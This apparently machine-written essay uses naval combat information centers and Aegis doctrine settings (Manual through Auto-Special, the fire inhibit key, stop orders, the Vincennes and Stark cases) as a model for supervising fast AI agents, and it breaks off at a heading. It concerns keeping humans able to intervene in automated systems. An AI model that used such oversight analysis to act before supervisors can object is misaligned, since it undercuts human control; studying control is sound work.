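# Naval combat information centers as a model for supervising fast autonomous systems

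## What a combat information center does, and how authority was shared before Aegis

A combat information center (CIC) is the room in a warship where the crew combines sensor reports and controls the ship's weapons. The United States Navy set up the first ones during the Second World War, when radar began to produce more information than an officer on the bridge could use. Allied navies copied the idea, often calling the room an operations room. Since the 1980s, crews of ships with the Aegis combat system, which connects radar, computers and missiles, have been able to hand part or all of the decision to fire to a computer, and to take it back.

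Navies therefore have long experience of the problem of staying in charge of a system that acts faster than people can think. People who supervise AI agents (AI models that carry out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running code or sending messages) have recently come to face the same problem. Part of the naval answer concerns machines, and part concerns the way officers share authority with one another, which was already established when the machines were introduced.

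### The people and the steps

Between 10 and 20 sailors stand watch in an American CIC at any time, according to officers interviewed for *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025). The room would look calm to a visitor. Everybody wears a headset, typically with a different voice circuit in each ear.

The captain holds the authority to fire. The tactical action officer (TAO) runs the combat information center on watch. Under the rules in the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an information sheet for junior officers, the captain designates every TAO in writing and usually delegates the authority to release weapons to the TAO. A more junior watch officer can run the center in peacetime, but the TAO takes over during wartime steaming and at battle stations.

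The best public description of the rest of the team comes from a simulation. *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense* (Calfee and Rowe, 2004) models the 11 people who run air defense on an Aegis cruiser that protects a whole carrier group. The ship's air warfare coordinator directs the detection and classification of aircraft and manages their identification. An identification supervisor interrogates unknown aircraft and starts radio queries and warnings when told to. A missile systems supervisor fires missiles when ordered. Others run the radar, listen for emissions from foreign radars, keep watch over friendly aircraft, maintain the data links to other ships, and repair equipment. Because this cruiser defends the group as well as itself, it has two TAOs and two air warfare coordinators, one pair for the ship and one for the group.

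Their work starts with a track, which is an object the ship's sensors are following, with a number, a position, a speed and an assigned identity. Identity is the hard part to establish, and the team first tries identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct military code is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since transponders fail and crews switch them off. Calfee and Rowe gave the aircraft in their simulation a chance of losing IFF for this reason. The team therefore considers other evidence too. Earlier research that Calfee and Rowe drew on found that air-defense officers compare a contact with mental templates built from 22 factors, including its emissions, course, altitude, point of origin and flight profile.

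The TAO will often "hook and look", which means selecting a track on the screen and working on it until its identity is clear. A former destroyer captain gave Ziezulewicz the example of an unknown track at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots toward the carrier, which would first suggest a returning American fighter. The captain said that doing this for a couple of aircraft is hard and doing it for fifteen is really hard. Sometimes the radar or the watch team swaps two tracks, so that one object gets the other's label. The group's air defense commander can also force an identity onto the shared data link, even when another ship disagrees.

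After identifying a contact, the crew issues radio warnings, ranks the threats, chooses a weapon, gets permission to fire, launches, and checks whether the shot worked. Naval writers call the whole sequence a kill chain because, as *Mapping AI to The Naval Kill Chain* (2023) explains, an interruption at any stage can break it. The many stages give an officer several chances to stop a mistaken shot, but a delay at any of them can lose the ship.

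### Approving, watching, and deciding in advance

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing because they are distracted, unsure or overloaded, the missile launches only in the second arrangement. Aegis uses both arrangements on a single ship.

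Predelegation means giving authority in advance, for stated conditions, to a subordinate or a machine. The captain's written designation of a TAO can do this for a person. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army Journal about how warships exercise command, shows how specific these grants of authority can be. A warfare officer might be allowed to answer a foreign warship's challenge with an authorized reply, provided the officer tells the captain immediately afterwards. The grant can widen as the threat grows or the enemy comes closer, and it can change when the captain leaves the room. Some decisions always stay with the captain. In the Australian navy, only the captain has the authority to launch Tomahawk cruise missiles at targets on land. Headquarters plans these attacks beforehand, and nobody has to decide in seconds.

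Under *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of the US Navy's regulations, a captain who delegates authority remains responsible for the safety and efficiency of the entire command. An officer who delegates a decision therefore has a strong reason to care about the limits on that delegation.

### The time budget

How many of these steps a crew can take depends on when it first sees the threat. Radar waves travel almost straight while the Earth curves away beneath them, so a missile that skims the waves stays hidden until it crosses the horizon. By plain geometry, an antenna at height h has its horizon at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. With h in metres this comes to about 3.57√h kilometres. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downward, and engineers allow for that by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger, which raises the factor to 4.12. The target's own height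 adds to the distance in the same way:

radar horizon in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height), with heights in metres

For an antenna 15 metres up and a missile 5 metres above the sea, this gives 4.12 × (3.87 + 2.24), or about 25 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 84 seconds. The aircraft at 10,000 feet and 340 knots would come over the same antenna's horizon about 240 kilometres away and need about 23 minutes to arrive. Doubling the height of the antenna gives the crew only 22 more seconds against the sea-skimmer, while doubling the missile's speed takes away 42.

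The crew has less than the full 84 seconds to act. Suppose it wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres from the ship, with an interceptor that averages 600 metres per second. The missile reaches the 5-kilometre mark after 67 seconds and the interceptor needs 8 seconds to get there, so the interceptor must launch by second 59. If the radar turns once every four seconds and needs three turns to establish a track, tracking uses another 12 seconds and leaves the crew about 47.

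Calfee and Rowe asked five experienced air-defense specialists how long a watchstander takes to make a decision. The proposed maximum was 30 seconds for a cautious person, 20 for a balanced one and 10 for an aggressive one, and the simulation drew actual times evenly from the range up to that maximum. If the identification supervisor, the air warfare coordinator and the TAO each made one such decision, one after another, three cautious people would overrun the 47 seconds about 45 percent of the time, three balanced people about 5 percent, and three aggressive people never. These figures are rough, because they rest on expert judgment rather than measurement and a good team overlaps its work. Still, they suggest that ordinary care can use up all the time available for a single missile. In a saturation attack, which involves more threats than the crew can handle one by one, the crew would not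 have that much time for each.

The general rule is that intervention works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

When an officer must approve each shot (a human in the loop), the main danger is that the enemy's missile will arrive before the officer decides. When the computer fires unless an officer stops it (a human on the loop), the ship's own missile may also hit the wrong target. The officer has from the moment the computer selects a target until the missile launches to prevent this, or until it hits if the crew can still destroy it in flight. If the computer fires two seconds after selecting the wrong aircraft, an officer who needs ten seconds to notice the error cannot prevent the launch, however good the stop button is.

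### From grease pencil to computer

Crews were falling behind well before anyone proposed letting a computer fire. Before radar, a captain could command from the bridge, see most of what mattered, and sleep in a cabin a few metres away. Radar produced information that nobody on the bridge could assemble quickly enough. The CIC came into common use in American ships during the Eastern Solomons campaign of 1942, and its crew worked by hand.

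David Boslaugh, a retired Navy captain who worked on the computer system that replaced manual plotting, describes the manual method in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*. Sailors read positions off radar scopes, worked out course and speed by hand, and wrote each track in grease pencil on a lighted sheet of plexiglass, in mirror image so that the officers on the other side could read it. Each ship plotted one wedge of the sky and passed its tracks to the others by voice radio. An officer called the evaluator assessed the resulting plot. The United States Fleet's *Radar Bulletin No. 6 (RADSIX) CIC Manual* specified that the evaluator have a switch to the ship's principal telephone circuits, and required the CIC officer to be qualified to take over as evaluator.

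The Japanese suicide attacks of 1944 and 1945 badly strained the system. By Boslaugh's figures, the kamikazes sank 71 Allied ships or damaged them beyond repair, put another 150 out of action for months, and killed more than 6,600 people. During one massed raid, John Connally, later Secretary of the Navy, was directing the fighters of an entire task force when the plotting teams were nearly overwhelmed. He had to stop supervising the whole force, just when it most needed supervision, to guide one pair of interceptors by radio. In October 1945 Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's wartime chief, complained to its technical bureaus of an "inability to handle more than a few raids simultaneously".

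Jet aircraft then roughly doubled the attackers' speed. In British exercises in 1948, manual teams coped with about 12 simultaneous raids but broke down when there were more than 20. Neither experience nor extra people prevented this. The US Navy ran similar trials in 1950. Its ships plotted only three quarters of the attackers, and officers assigned guns or fighters to only about three quarters of those, so some 44 percent of the attackers would have met no defense. The Navy kept the results quiet. These results are the best argument for automation in this history, since they show a limit that a bigger or better-drilled team could not remove.

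The Navy's remedy was the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS). Two engineering officers conceived it in 1955, and the Navy tested it at sea in 1961 and 1962. Its computers stored the tracks, exchanged them with other ships by data link, and drew the same picture on every console. The largest program dealt with threats and weapons. According to ETHW's *Building the U.S. Navy's First Seagoing Digital System*, it calculated how close each hostile or unidentified track would come and when, took account of speed, altitude and likely armament, ranked the tracks by danger, and recommended a weapon for each. A human remained in the loop, because an officer, the ship's weapons coordinator, could ask for trial intercepts from other ships or fighters and then made the assignment.

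Many officers did not want the advice. In 1962 some of the prospective captains of new missile frigates came to the project office and said that "no damned computer was going to tell them what to do", and that they would go to sea and leave it switched off. Boslaugh and his colleagues answered that NTDS would aid a captain's judgment and would never fire on its own. Boslaugh, who was a member of the project, tells the story as one of progress against stubbornness and gives the captains' side little room. But the captains had a point. A ranked list that arrives when seconds count will steer the decision, whoever formally makes it, so it matters a good deal who writes the ranking rules.

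Navy headquarters seems to have recognized this. It placed the programming centers under the Pacific and Atlantic fleet commanders, reasoning that the programs would embody tactical doctrine, which the fleet had to control. The engineers at the Bureau of Ships, who had wanted the centers for themselves, felt they had sold their souls to the devil. For the threat program, the project officers asked operational commands and other Navy activities to nominate experts in air defense, and a committee of 13 wrote down the existing rules of anti-air warfare before adding new ones that used the computer's speed. When the Pacific Fleet's staff asked in 1961 what would happen if the computers failed, a project officer replied that the consoles would still work as ordinary radar displays and that the ships would keep their plotting boards.

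The Navy next moved control of missile firing into NTDS. In the first NTDS ships, the computer passed targets to a separate weapons system, whose own operators loaded and fired the missiles. Boslaugh's *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS* recounts how the project officers proposed in 1960 to merge the two. The merger would remove 7,000 pounds of equipment from high in the ship, take two people off its battle stations, and save a few seconds of reaction time. The Navy agreed and chose the frigate *Wainwright*, due for completion in 1966, to be the first ship with the merged system. Boslaugh also repeats a legend that one veteran weapons engineer applied for retirement on hearing that the firing key would move to NTDS.

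A person still pressed that key, but the computer now maintained the tactical picture, ranked the threats, proposed the weapon and sent the order to the launcher. The human only had to decide whether to approve the proposal. Aegis made it possible to write some of those approvals in advance. The naval historian Norman Friedman explains in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* that NTDS kept its fairly simple what-if software in the same computer as the tactical picture, whereas Aegis has a separate computer that applies tactical doctrine to the picture, using software the ship controls on board.

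### Command by negation

Officers had meanwhile learned to work without explicit approval from their superiors. Under command by negation, which Australian and allied texts call command by veto, a subordinate acts on his own judgment and reports the action, and the superior speaks up only to forbid it. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto* traces the practice to the years between the Second World War and the 1950s, when aircraft and then guided weapons sped up combat so much that no captain could stay well enough informed, day and night, to make every decision personally.

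The practice also works between ships. The U.S. Naval Institute's *CWC Revisited* (1986) describes how Captain Stuart Landersman of the US Navy devised the composite warfare commander concept in the late 1970s. The concept gives a force separate commanders for tasks such as air defense and hunting submarines. Current doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff requires each of them to act without delay and always keep the officer in tactical command informed. But that officer retains close control of power projection, which includes strikes on land, and the "coordinators" who manage shared resources such as helicopters carry out tasks but may not initiate actions.

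Silence can count as consent only if the superior knows what the subordinate is about to do and has time to object. The Australian article's definition includes this condition by requiring the delegate to act within defined limits and in the presence of the delegating officer, either in the same room or on a voice circuit. The article also says that the two must share an understanding of the tactical situation, and that the method suits defensive and procedural actions with preplanned responses. Attacks the ship initiates rarely have to happen so fast.

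The captain does not always have a chance to object. A warfare officer who sees a missile seconds away may fire in self-defense and tell the captain afterwards, and navies expect this. The captain then has no veto. The officer is acting on predelegated authority, and protection against a mistake has to come from the limits the captain set earlier and from the officer's training. The same applies when the subordinate is a computer, except that the time to object may be much shorter. The captain's silence can count as consent only if the computer shows what it is about to do and then waits long enough for a person to understand it and refuse.

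## How Aegis divides the decision to fire between captain and computer

Aegis lets a captain choose, separately for each kind of threat, whether the computer must wait for a person before it fires. The Navy publishes little about how crews make that choice. The fullest public account is in Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018). Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, visited the Navy's Aegis school at Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. The account therefore rests largely on one experienced officer's description of good practice and on a demonstration that Galluch arranged for Scharre.

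### The parts of the system and the rules that govern them

Three parts of Aegis matter most for the decision to fire. The first is the SPY-1 radar. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), it can search for targets, track more than 100 of them and guide missiles, all at the same time. It steers its beam electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it can recheck a new contact immediately. A ship with a turning radar might spend 12 of its 84 seconds confirming the track of a sea-skimming missile, and an Aegis ship saves most of that time.

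The radar passes its tracks to the command and decision computer, which uses rules entered by the crew to determine the response to each one. If the response is to engage, the weapons control system carries out the launch. *Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text, lists nine elements of Aegis, including the missile, the launcher and the displays. One element continuously tests the equipment so that the system can switch to backups when something fails.

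Crews control the radar, the command and decision computer and the weapons control system through doctrine statements. These are rules the crew enters into Aegis, in the form "if a track meets these conditions, do this", to set which tracks the computer may act on and what it may do about them. The training text does not list the possible conditions, and the Navy does not seem to have published them anywhere else. But a condition can only refer to data the computer holds about a track, such as its identity, position, altitude, speed or course. A doctrine statement cannot take account of an airliner's late takeoff, or of a pilot listening to the wrong radio channel, unless somebody has turned that fact into data.

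The word "doctrine" causes some confusion because naval officers also use it for the manuals on how to fight a ship. *Fighting Doctrine*, a teaching slide from the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School (SWOS), warns captains not to confuse those manuals with battle orders, which a captain writes for the crew of one particular ship. Doctrine statements differ from both because the captain approves them for the computer to carry out.

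Work on the statements begins months before a ship deploys. Galluch told Scharre that each ship has a doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis. The board considers the expected missions, the intelligence assessments and the region, then recommends a set of statements to the captain, who approves it. A destroyer bound for the Western Pacific might need different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles behave differently. At sea, the captain can activate statements one at a time, in packages, or all together with one button. Galluch said this takes seconds if the crew has built and tested the statements beforehand.

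Crews sort the doctrine packages into two general categories. They use non-saturation doctrine when they have time to evaluate each potential threat carefully, and saturation doctrine when an attack doesn't leave them that time. Scharre asked why the crew doesn't do everything manually, given how quickly it can launch a missile that way. Galluch answered that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But if several cruise missiles arrive from different directions while a watch of ten or twelve people is also controlling fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting a gun battle with patrol boats, the watch can miss one. "You want the man in the loop as much as possible," Galluch said, until the team is overwhelmed.

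For most of a deployment, no weapons doctrine is active. Galluch described being comfortable sailing around the Gulf for months with the doctrine statements tested and ready but inactive. Because an inactive rule cannot select the wrong aircraft, keeping the rules inactive limits the risk more than any refinement of them could.

### The four settings

In the Manual setting, the computer still maintains the picture of tracks, but the crew must choose which track to engage, work out a firing solution (where and how to send the missile so that it meets the target), and fire.

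Semi-Auto is the least automated of the three settings that use weapons doctrine. When a track matches a Semi-Auto statement, the computer helps produce the firing solution, but a person still makes the final decision.

Auto SM automates more of the process of firing the Standard Missile (SM), the ship's main anti-aircraft weapon. The word "Auto" is misleading, because someone must still take a positive action before the missile launches.

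In the Auto-Special setting, the computer fires on matching tracks unless a person stops it. Auto-Special is the only one of the four settings with a human on the loop.

In the first three settings, a person still takes the last step, but needs to know less about the target in each setting than in the one before. A sailor who has built the firing solution by hand has looked at the track for most of a minute, while one who approves a finished solution in Auto SM may have looked at it for a few seconds. The missile captains who objected to computer advice in 1962 were worried about something like this, and keeping a human in the loop does not by itself address their concern.

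The crew attaches a setting to each doctrine statement rather than to the whole ship, so one statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. This division of authority seems sensible because it matches the amount of automation to both the time available and the chance of a mistake. A mistaken shot at an aircraft could kill friends or civilians, while very few innocent objects fly like a cruise missile, just above the waves at 600 knots.

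Two statements that are each reasonable may overlap, creating a new kind of error in which a track meant for the cautious rule also meets the conditions of the automatic one. Galluch told Scharre that crews look for such overlaps when they test their packages. The public accounts do not explain which statement prevails when two match.

Scharre thinks Aegis automation captures the captain's intent, while the Army's Patriot crews in 2003 had to rely on rules that the system's designers had written years earlier. Galluch said the aim was to make sure "there is a conscious decision to fire a weapon". In Auto-Special this is true in a limited sense, because the captain consciously decides that the ship should fire on anything that meets certain conditions, and may have decided this before the track in question existed. The computer's shot will be the one the captain would have ordered if the captain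 foresaw the situation well, but the rule will also apply to situations the review board never considered.

### Written orders, tests and a key

Only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can predelegate this authority to the TAO on watch, but only in writing, as part of the ship's official orders. Captains also bring experience to the decision. According to Scharre, Galluch, for example, had 18 years in the service and had served on three other Aegis ships before taking command of the destroyer *Ramage*.

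SWOS's *Battle Orders*, which the Navy used for teaching, supports this part of the account. It told future captains to state in their written orders how much latitude the TAO has when releasing weapons. It also recommended setting engagement criteria and planned responses in advance, so that a crew could move quickly from peace to combat. By the late 1980s, SWOS instructors had seen ships with no battle orders, ships with single-page "fight and win" philosophies, and ships with orders as long as books. The Navy began to press captains harder about battle orders after an Iraqi jet hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987. Trainers and superiors might review the orders, but SWOS expected the most thorough review to come from the ship's own war council and watch teams, who are best able to find gaps because they will have to act on the orders.

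A second safeguard is the fire inhibit switch, a hardware switch that blocks every missile launch, whatever command the software sends, until a sailor turns its key. Inserting the key turns on a red light. Turning it to the right changes the light to green and makes the weapons live. When the light is red or the key is removed, the firing circuit is dead and, according to Galluch, no voltage can reach the missile "to light the wick".

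The switch lets the crew test the rules where they will use them. When the ship arrives in an operating area, the crew activates its weapons doctrine with the switch off and watches for anything that would have caused the ship to fire. Real surroundings produce things that no one would think to put in a simulation. A former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz that sand in the air over the Red Sea can make long streaks on the radar display that look like an object heading for the ship at 780 knots, and then vanish. A rule that depended heavily on speed might match one of these streaks.

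A test with no false matches is only limited evidence that they are rare. If false matches happen at random, at a steady average rate, and the crew sees none in T hours, then by a standard rule of thumb the crew can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/T per hour. After a clean 24-hour test, the true rate could still be one false match every eight hours, and after a clean 30-day test, one every ten days. That is a good reason to leave doctrine inactive until the ship expects a fight, as Galluch did. Testing also cannot show how a rule will treat an aircraft that does not appear during the test.

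The switch cuts the firing circuit without relying on the software, so it works whether the error comes from a badly written statement, a programming fault or a false radar track. However, it blocks all firing. The TAO cannot use it to protect one aircraft while the ship fires at a missile behind it, and a ship with its key at red cannot shoot back.

### The demonstration at Dahlgren

Galluch showed Scharre the settings in the school's simulator, playing the captain while qualified sailors sat at the consoles they would use at sea. The Navy let Scharre describe what happened but not record the exact commands.

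The team began in Manual. A simulated track appeared, Galluch ordered the team to target it, and three sailors reported as they finished each step of the firing solution. Galluch ordered the TAO to turn the key to green, then gave the order to fire. The sequence took well under a minute by Scharre's watch. The TAO turned the key back to red as soon as the missile launched.

The team activated Semi-Auto doctrine and repeated the exercise. The computer produced part of the firing solution, which cut the time by more than half. They then ran the exercise in Auto SM, but Scharre doesn't give a time for that run. The sailors still turned the key and fired.

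For Auto-Special, the team activated the doctrine but left the key at red. A simulated threat appeared, but no missile fired because the firing circuit was dead. Galluch ordered the key turned to green. Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before a sailor announced that the missiles were away. The TAO turned the key back. In a last run, the team let the computer fire in Auto-Special and then pressed a button to abort the shot. A few seconds later the missile disappeared from the radar, destroyed in flight.

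Scharre gives no exact figures, but 45 seconds per shot in Manual, 20 in Semi-Auto and 5 in Auto-Special would fit his description. A crew might have 47 seconds to launch against a sea-skimming missile. If it handled one target at a time, it could take one shot in Manual, two in Semi-Auto and nine in Auto-Special. These numbers are only illustrative, because a real team overlaps its work and a ship can guide only a limited number of missiles at once. But against four missiles arriving together, a crew in Manual would probably be in serious trouble.

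Scharre concluded that the sailors did not really trust the automation, and that this was the point. That inference is fair but limited, because the demonstration involved a single expected target and a team with nothing else to do. The crew had time to keep the key at red until Galluch ordered otherwise. A person therefore had to act before the missile could launch, which in practice put a human back in the loop. In the saturation attack for which the Navy intends Auto-Special, turning the key back after each shot would lose the speed that justified the setting. The key would have to stay at green, and the crew would have to rely on noticing a bad choice within a few seconds or destroying the missile after launch.

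### How far official documents bear Scharre out

Scharre's account is from 2018 or earlier, and the Navy regularly upgrades Aegis, but official documents confirm the account's outline. The Navy's 2021 fact file still describes the computer-based command and decision element as the core of Aegis. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the military specification for combat system manuals, requires manuals to explain how the crew enters doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions to threats", and to describe the system's capabilities and limitations in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. However, the specification lists three modes rather than Scharre's four, and does not name Auto SM, Auto-Special or the fire inhibit switch.

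Older teaching slides support the idea that automation and the power to fire are separate controls. The slides cover weapon postures, the standard peacetime states of readiness for a ship's weapons. According to SWOS's *Weapon Posture 1*, a ship in that posture has its firing devices installed and may have its weapons direction system in "auto track/auto engage" if the captain wishes, but it cannot fire anything until operators take further action. SWOS's *Weapon System Postures* explains that the postures let a crew see quickly which safeguards it must relax before firing, and let a group commander put every ship into a known state with one order.

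SWOS's *Weapon Postures & ROE* describes the postures as a prudent way to reduce the risk of accidental firing, but says they "may impede ability to defend own ship". It leaves captains responsible for moving to a higher state of readiness in time and for telling their superiors that they have done so. The key involves the same trade-off between preventing accidental firing and being able to defend the ship.

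The Navy no longer has to wait until the next deployment to apply what it learns to the captain's rules. Defense Daily (2025) reported that the Navy had used a feedback loop 55 times in 15 months of Red Sea combat to make quick tactical and software updates, sending them to ships over the air. Faster updates help when an enemy changes its methods, but a crew may end up operating a system that behaves differently from the one it tested, unless it tests again after each update.

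The Pentagon revised its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. Scharre (2023) noted that the new version kept the policy's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", but softened a requirement on testing. Training and testing now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will perform as intended, rather than "ensure" it. The change is realistic, because passing a test can prove little.

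Scharre wrote that Aegis had gone nearly 30 years without another disaster like the one in 1988, when the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. But in December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that Navy officials later disclosed they had found software problems in Aegis across the fleet, including in the way it handled IFF, and had spent more than $55 million correcting its deficiencies. Scharre's description of careful crews may well be accurate for the crews Scharre saw, but it isn't evidence that every ship meets that standard after a year of hard use.

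### Orders to stop

Different fire control orders have different effects on a missile already in flight, so a commander who wants to stop a shot needs to give the right one. These orders are one of three tools for managing an air defense battle, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025). The others are warning conditions and weapons control status, which sets how freely units may fire in general. Commanders can delegate authority for all three to the tactical level.

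The U.S. Marine Corps' *Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a list of code words that all the American services share, defines the main orders:

| Order | What the crew must do | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Stop firing on a designated target, as an emergency | The crew destroys them |
| Cease fire | Stop firing and do not open fire, but continue to track | They continue to the target |
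| Cease engagement | Stop action against a specified target | They continue to the target, under the air-to-air definition |

"Hold fire" is the strongest of the three orders, though it sounds like the mildest, because it also destroys missiles already in flight. If an officer sees a missile heading for a friendly aircraft and calls "cease fire", the missile continues. The compilers evidently saw this danger, since they added a note under "hold fire" that "cease fire" does not destroy missiles in flight.

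The meaning of "break engage" is less clear. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes Navy investigators criticizing an officer who did not order anyone to "break engage, hold fire, or cease fire" for almost five minutes during the *Gettysburg* incident. So it is a current order, but the shared list has no entry for it. The nearest entry is "cease engagement", whose air-to-air definition begins with an instruction to break the engagement on one target and prepare to engage another. If the two are equivalent, missiles in flight continue, but the similar wording doesn't prove that they are. A crew would need to know what happens to missiles in flight before it had to use the order.

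The terms "abort" and "bittersweet" can also mislead. Scharre wrote that Galluch's team aborted a missile in flight, but in the U.S. Marine Corps list "abort" means to end an attack before weapons release. The effect Scharre saw is that of "hold fire". "Bittersweet" is the code word for notifying people of a possible friendly-fire situation, and somebody still has to order them to stop.

### An invented example

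The following doctrine statement and tracks are invented, and real statements may look quite different. Suppose a captain has approved this rule for a ship that expects attacks by sea-skimming cruise missiles:

*Fire automatically, unless a person objects, on any air track that has neither a friendly nor a neutral identity, is below 300 feet, is faster than 450 knots, is within 40 kilometres, and is on a course that will bring it within 5 kilometres of this ship.*

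In Scharre's terms this is an Auto-Special statement. Three tracks approach. The cruise missile is 16 feet above the water and has just crossed the horizon. The airliner is climbing away from a coastal airport and answering IFF with a civilian code, so the crew has marked it neutral. The friendly jet is returning to the carrier at a height and speed that a former captain told Ziezulewicz was typical, but its IFF has failed, so it appears as unknown.

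| Condition | Cruise missile | Airliner | Friendly jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither friendly nor neutral | Met (unknown) | Not met (neutral) | Met (unknown) |
| Below 300 feet | Met (16) | Not met (14,000) | Not met (10,000) |
| Faster than 450 knots | Met (583) | Not met (350) | Not met (340) |
| Within 40 km | Met (25) | Met (30) | Met (20) |
| Passing within 5 km | Met | Met | Met |
| Result | Computer fires | No automatic shot | No automatic shot |

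The rule works in all three cases, though by different margins. The airliner fails three conditions, so a single mistake is not enough to make the computer fire on it. If a sailor wrongly labels it hostile, its height and speed still keep the computer from firing. Scharre argues on similar grounds that a computer following well-written doctrine would not have fired on the airliner that the *Vincennes* destroyed. That is plausible for a rule like this one. If the rule had been only "fire on anything hostile that is heading for the ship", the computer would have repeated the crew's mistake and fired sooner.

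The word "hostile" also has two meanings. In the shared code list, a controller who calls an aircraft "hostile" over the radio means that it is an enemy and that the rules of engagement allow a shot. The list includes a warning not to confuse this with the data-link identity of the same name. A computer rule that tests the data-link label therefore checks how someone classified the track, which may not amount to permission to fire.

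The friendly jet does not meet two of the statement's conditions. Its broken IFF has removed a third protection, and the pilot may not know about the fault. The jet is safe only while it stays high or slow. Air defenders therefore give returning aircraft set routes, speeds and altitudes, and the code list has a word, "gopher", for an unknown contact that has not kept to them. But a pilot with battle damage who comes home low and fast could still meet every condition in the statement.

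Suppose the enemy starts using slow drones. They fly much like ordinary aircraft, so the rule doesn't cover them. The review board drafts a second statement that keeps the conditions on identity, distance and course but raises the height limit to 12,000 feet and lowers the minimum speed to 80 knots. The friendly jet now meets all five conditions. So would the airliner if it were mislabeled while descending to land. Only identity now separates these aircraft from a target, and it is the information most likely to be wrong.

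A careful captain would leave the first statement in Auto-Special and put the second in Auto SM, so that somebody has to act before the ship fires at a possible drone. Drones are slower than cruise missiles, so the crew has time for this step. But the sailor at the console is looking at the same unknown track that the computer is processing. The extra step helps only if the crew uses it to check something the rule did not test, for instance by trying the radio or asking the carrier which aircraft are still due back. On the *Gettysburg*, a person made the decision to fire at a jet that the crew had mistaken for a cruise missile.

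Suppose the crew mistakenly fires at the friendly jet when it is 20 kilometres away and flying toward the ship. An interceptor averaging 600 metres per second will close on it at about 775 metres per second and reach it after about 26 seconds. An officer who realizes the error and calls "hold fire" at second 15 may still save the aircraft, provided a sailor can send the destruct command at once. Calling "cease fire" will not save it, even at second 2, because that order lets missiles already in flight continue. If the jet is 5 kilometres away, the interceptor's flight lasts about 6 seconds, which leaves hardly any time to give either order.

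## The Stark and the Vincennes, 1987–1988

In May 1987 the USS Stark failed to defend itself against an attacking jet in the Persian Gulf, and in July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner there. The United States Navy was in the Gulf to protect tankers during the Iran-Iraq War, in which both sides were attacking merchant ships. Each crew had a few minutes to judge the intent of an approaching aircraft's pilot.

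### The Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate *Stark*, apparently by mistake, killing 37 sailors. The ship's crew knew about the jet from an American radar aircraft, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis by an Air Force captain at the Naval Postgraduate School.

The *Stark* carried a Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find an incoming missile and shoot at it without an order. The crew had left the gun in standby and didn't switch it to automatic mode before the missiles hit, so it never fired. Standby had been a reasonable guard against accidents while nobody expected an attack from Iraq, but it made the ship's last defense depend on somebody noticing the danger in time.

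The attack on the *Stark* changed what the Navy asked of its captains. The best source is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in an endorsement to the report that revised rules of engagement told commanders they "do not have to be shot at before responding". A standing order for ships in the Gulf read: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Fogarty counted the memory of the *Stark* among the reasons the captain of the *Vincennes* fired.

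The cruiser *Vincennes* had two Phalanx guns. On the day it shot down the airliner, one was broken and the other was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" order on it. Unlike the *Stark*'s crew, the *Vincennes* crew had the working gun ready, but they kept it from firing by itself.

### The gun battle and the late flight

Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's computers, which recorded every track and many of the buttons that operators pressed. But the tapes do not show what the captain and the senior officers did at their own consoles, and Dotterway notes that nobody recorded the internal voice circuit on which the crew discussed the aircraft. The times below are Greenwich Mean Time, three and a half hours behind Iranian time.

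Early on 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats were threatening merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. At 6:15 the *Vincennes*'s helicopter reported that one of the gunboats had fired on it. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser toward the boats at high speed, together with the frigate *Elmer Montgomery*. Two boats turned toward the American ships, Rogers asked for permission to fire, and at 6:43 both ships opened fire with their guns.

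Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. It was scheduled to leave at 6:20 but left 27 minutes late, at 6:47. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airport, and on the two previous mornings one had begun a patrol at 7:00, only 13 minutes later than the airliner's takeoff time.

The *Vincennes*'s crew was also under a standing instruction to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Airliners made up most of the expected traffic, and Bandar Abbas had ten civilian departures scheduled that day. But American ships had issued 150 radio challenges in the preceding month, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so in a crew's recent experience, an aircraft that needed challenging was nearly always military.

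### Seven minutes

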